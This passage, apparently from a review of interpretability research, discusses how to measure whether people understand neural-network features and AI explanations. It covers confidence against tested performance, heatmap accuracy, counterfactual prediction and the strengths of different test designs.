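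The traditional account of the illusion is that people mistake recognising what kind of thing something is for being able to explain it. Interpreters could make a similar mistake. Someone who looks at twenty pictures of rivers and lakes can easily write "bodies of water in natural landscapes", but they may never have considered whether the feature responds to ice, puddles or swimming pools. A test that accepts any fluent description can't distinguish this person from someone who knows how the feature responds in those cases.

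The illusion of understanding may be smaller for features than for devices, because knowing which inputs activate a feature requires no knowledge of mechanism. It may be more like knowing facts, and people judge their knowledge of facts more accurately. But people usually notice when they can't recall a capital city, whereas someone who labels a feature "water" gets no such signal that the label is incomplete.

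Researchers could find out whether taking a test changes people's estimates of their own understanding by asking them to estimate their score on new inputs, testing them without feedback, and asking for a second estimate. A comparison group would copy out text between the two estimates, to show how much estimates change without a test. The actual scores would show whether either estimate was accurate.

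### Predicting decisions and naming the rule

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared what people can predict about an AI with what they can describe and how well they think they understand it. They showed 200 participants wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line had random ups and downs plus an added peak (class A) or valley (class B). The random peaks and valleys were similar in size to the added one, so participants needed help to find it.

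This help was a heatmap showing which part of the line the decision depended on. It didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley, so participants had to work out the rule. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. One group saw the heatmap in the right place, while the researchers moved it for the other three so that it overlapped the correct region by 85%, 70% or 55%.

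| Overlap with the correct region | Average correct predictions | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Most of the benefit disappeared when the heatmap was 30% out of place, while the effect of a 15% error was unclear. Many studies of network features also show people heatmaps, so errors in the heatmaps could make a readable feature look unreadable.

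The average for the first group combines people who did very well with people who were close to guessing. Twenty-three of the 51 made at least 16 correct predictions out of 20. Of these, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one, such as the line's overall trend, and two reported no pattern. Luck can't explain the high scores of the 11 who didn't name the right rule, because someone who guessed would have only a 0.6% chance of doing so well.

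These 11 people may have relied on remembered cases, as the exemplar view suggests. They may also have known more than they could put into words, since wavy lines are hard to describe. A further test could separate the two explanations by showing people who say that the AI goes by the overall trend a line that rises overall but has a valley in the highlighted region. If they correctly predict class B, they are not using the rule they stated.

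Naming the rule was better evidence of predicting well than predicting well was of naming the rule, but only when the heatmap was accurate. In the first group, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule also scored at least 80% on prediction. With 85% overlap, only 8 of 17 did. A person who knows to look for a peak can still pick the wrong one if the heatmap is misplaced. The standard for naming the rule was also generous, since a brief mention of peaks could count as correct.

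Twenty-three people across the four groups described only the heatmap, saying, for example, that the AI concentrated on the highlighted areas. They knew where to look but hadn't identified what to look for there. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) identifies the same limitation in heatmaps for image models and gives it as a reason to also study the concepts a model uses.

Baer and colleagues' experiment used no real network, and its rule was simpler than many learned features. The researchers therefore knew exactly which answers were correct, but the experiment doesn't show how often people can predict a real feature without being able to describe it.

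### Confidence compared with performance

After the test, participants rated statements about the explanations. With fully accurate heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI works. With less accurate heatmaps, 40% agreed at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap, although nobody in either of these groups scored above 75% on the test.

Averaged over the four groups, no rating correlated above 0.24 with the number of correct predictions. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 for people with accurate heatmaps and mostly near zero for the rest. Baer and colleagues conclude that ratings were informative only when explanations were fully correct, and mainly among people who predicted well.

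The near-zero correlations at the two lowest levels of overlap are weaker evidence than they seem. If everyone had guessed on all 20 lines, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 13.1 and 12.5 points, so most of the differences between people's scores in these groups were probably luck, which no rating could predict. With 85% overlap, the standard deviation was 17.9 points and some people did very well, yet most ratings still had almost no relation to performance. That group is the best evidence that people's sense of understanding can be uninformative even when some of them do understand.

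Earlier studies had found similar gaps between felt and tested understanding. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that people's preferences and trust did not predict how well they performed with an AI's help. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people using AI explanations had an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they overestimated how well they understood. People's high confidence in DINOv2's features, despite low scores for clicking and agreement, fits this pattern.

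Ratings are still useful because people may stop using an explanation they find confusing or tiring, even if they would have done well on a test. Researchers who want to know what people can predict need to measure that separately.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Baer and colleagues used forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) contrasts this with counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. The paper credits this distinction to Hase and Bansal.

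Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the second method with yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question such as "Do all birds fly?", a language model's answer, and a follow-up question such as "Do some birds fly?". They then predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. The study used 50 original questions with seven follow-ups each, and compared predictions made with and without the model's explanation of its first answer.

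The explanations made people's predictions more accurate. Baer and colleagues' study couldn't show whether an explanation was better than none, because everyone in it had some explanation. But better predictions don't prove that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Hong and Roth were interested in usefulness because earlier research had raised doubts about whether models' explanations accurately describe how the models reach their answers.

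How useful an explanation seems also depends on its reader and on the questions. Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger model's by about 15, partly because the stronger model already predicted fairly well without them. The gain also varied with the method of altering the questions.

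A participant can do well on such a test by assuming that the model will repeat its first answer. If 70% of the follow-ups have the same answer as the original, a participant who does this scores 70% without understanding the model. Researchers can prevent this by including equal numbers of follow-ups with changed and unchanged answers.

The same method would work for network features. A person could read a passage that activates a feature, then predict whether the feature will still activate after a small edit. If the feature responds to "stop" after "don't", changing "don't stop" to "please stop" would show whether the person had noticed the context or only the word. The rest of the passage would stay the same, so the person could not work out the answer from its general subject.

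### Useful explanations and misleading ones

Studies of heatmaps for image models were less encouraging. Baer and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Colin and colleagues in which people learned from heatmaps shown with a model's answers, then predicted its answers to new images. Heatmaps that scored higher on standard measures of correctness did not clearly help people more, and on some datasets people did worse with them. Fel reports that heatmaps were good enough for spotting a model's biases in simple cases but of little use in complex ones.

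The heatmaps in the 2022 study came from different methods, so they also differed in complexity and appearance. Baer and colleagues avoided this by changing only the position of the highlighted region. Their results suggest that correctness does matter when people have no other information to rely on, at least if the errors are large.

People can also learn something false from an explanation. Baer and colleagues cite a study by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, both while they had help and afterwards, when they worked alone. In a similar study by Morrison and colleagues, incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds, especially non-experts.

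Participants in both studies had to classify the pictures themselves, so neither study tested whether people understood the AI. The studies do suggest that people may keep believing an inaccurate feature description after seeing evidence against it. For example, a newcomer who reads "birds" as the description of a feature that responds to feathers may keep expecting it to respond to birds. Researchers could test for this by giving one group a wrong description and another group none, then showing both groups the same corrective examples.

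### Inferring attributes from category membership

Besides sorting things into categories, people use categories to infer attributes they can't see, which psychologists call category-based induction. Someone told that an animal in the next room is a dog will expect it to have four legs and bark. The woodpecker enzyme studies used a version of this task.

For a network feature, an experimenter could cover a picture, tell people that it strongly activates the feature, and ask what it is likely to show. Suppose that 70% of the pictures that activate the feature show cat faces and 30% show car fronts. Someone who has noticed both kinds should give whiskers about a 70% chance and headlights about 30%, while someone who has noticed only the cats would be nearly certain of whiskers.

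Asking about a covered picture has an advantage over asking people to sort inputs, because people have to think of the possibilities themselves. Both people would get full marks on a sorting test that happened to include only cats and dogs. However, their answers about the covered picture would also reflect general knowledge, such as the fact that cats have whiskers, so the questions should be about attributes that distinguish the feature from what it seems to be about.

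Arthur Markman and Brian Ross argued in a 2003 review that what people learn about a category depends on how they use it. People who learn by sorting items tend to focus on what distinguishes the categories, while those who learn by filling in a missing attribute tend to learn more about what each category's members are like and how their attributes are related.

By this reasoning, someone who practises choosing between strongly and weakly activating pictures may learn one reliable difference between them and little else. If the feature responds to dogs' ears and none of the weakly activating pictures shows an animal, the person can choose correctly by looking for any animal. Practice at predicting the covered part of a picture might teach the person more about the dogs, but less about where the feature stops responding.

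To test this, researchers could train one group by sorting and another by inference on the same features, then give both groups both tests. If each group did better on the task it had practised, a single test would underestimate what some people had learned. It would also mean that interpreters should practise the task they will later do.

### What each kind of test can establish

A person can score well on any test of understanding by using some strategy that doesn't require the knowledge the test is meant to measure. The table lists the main designs for testing how well a person understands a feature.

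| Test | How someone could pass without understanding | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rate your own understanding | Recognise the subject of the examples and feel confident | The person feels that they understand |
| Choose which of two inputs activates the feature | Eliminate the wrong option, or match the right one to an example | The person can tell such inputs apart |
| Name or describe the feature | Name the most obvious subject of the examples | The person can say what the examples seem to have in common |
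| Point to where the feature responds | Click on the main object | The person can locate the response, if it is often somewhere less obvious |
| Judge borderline cases and near misses | Always answer "no", if few of the inputs activate the feature | The person knows roughly where the feature stops responding, if both answers are equally common |
| Infer what a hidden input is like | Rely on general knowledge of the subject | The person knows what the feature's inputs tend to have in common |
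| Predict how changing the feature affects the model's output | Assume that the feature promotes whatever it responds to | The person knows what the feature contributes, if this often differs from what activates it |

The last test needs features whose effects people can't guess just from knowing what activates them. If turning up a feature for cats makes a language model write about cats, anyone who knows that the feature responds to cats can guess the effect. But if it makes words such as "cute" more likely instead, a correct prediction shows that the person has also learned something about how the feature affects the output.

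In a control that works for all seven designs, some participants study examples of a different feature and then take the same test. Their scores show how well people can do through elimination, general knowledge or a habit of answering "no". Their ratings show how confident people become after studying examples that tell them nothing about the feature being tested.

The order of the tests also matters, because writing a description may lead people to settle on a rule and follow it, even if they would have predicted better by comparing cases. Asking for predictions first avoids this, as long as participants get no feedback that would help them write the description.

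### When a limited grasp is enough

Few people could pass all these tests for any feature, and many purposes don't require it. Keil similarly points out that individual scientists' theories have gaps and that scientists often rely on hunches and rough outlines, yet science still helps people intervene in the world and test hypotheses. Most researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest understanding of how the signals become images, and depend on colleagues who know more.

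How much an interpreter needs to know likewise depends on the job. The invented feature for baseball scores, for example, also responds weakly to times of day. Someone who uses only its strongest activations can ignore the times, so a test on strong activations is enough. Someone who wants to switch the feature off, so that a model stops reporting scores, should also have to predict the effects of that change, because it might affect how the model writes times.

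The 11 people who predicted the decisions of Baer and colleagues' simulated AI without naming its rule also had a useful ability, since they could probably keep predicting its decisions about similar lines. But they would be less able to explain the rule to a colleague, and their predictions might fail on different kinds of lines.

Relying on others works only if someone has the missing knowledge. A scientist can turn to a specialist in brain scanning, but often nobody has studied a particular network feature closely, and the only source is a description written by a model. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that trust in the source can strengthen the illusion. Interpreters who rely on an automated description therefore need separate evidence that it is accurate enough for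 the job, because their own feeling of understanding can't show this.
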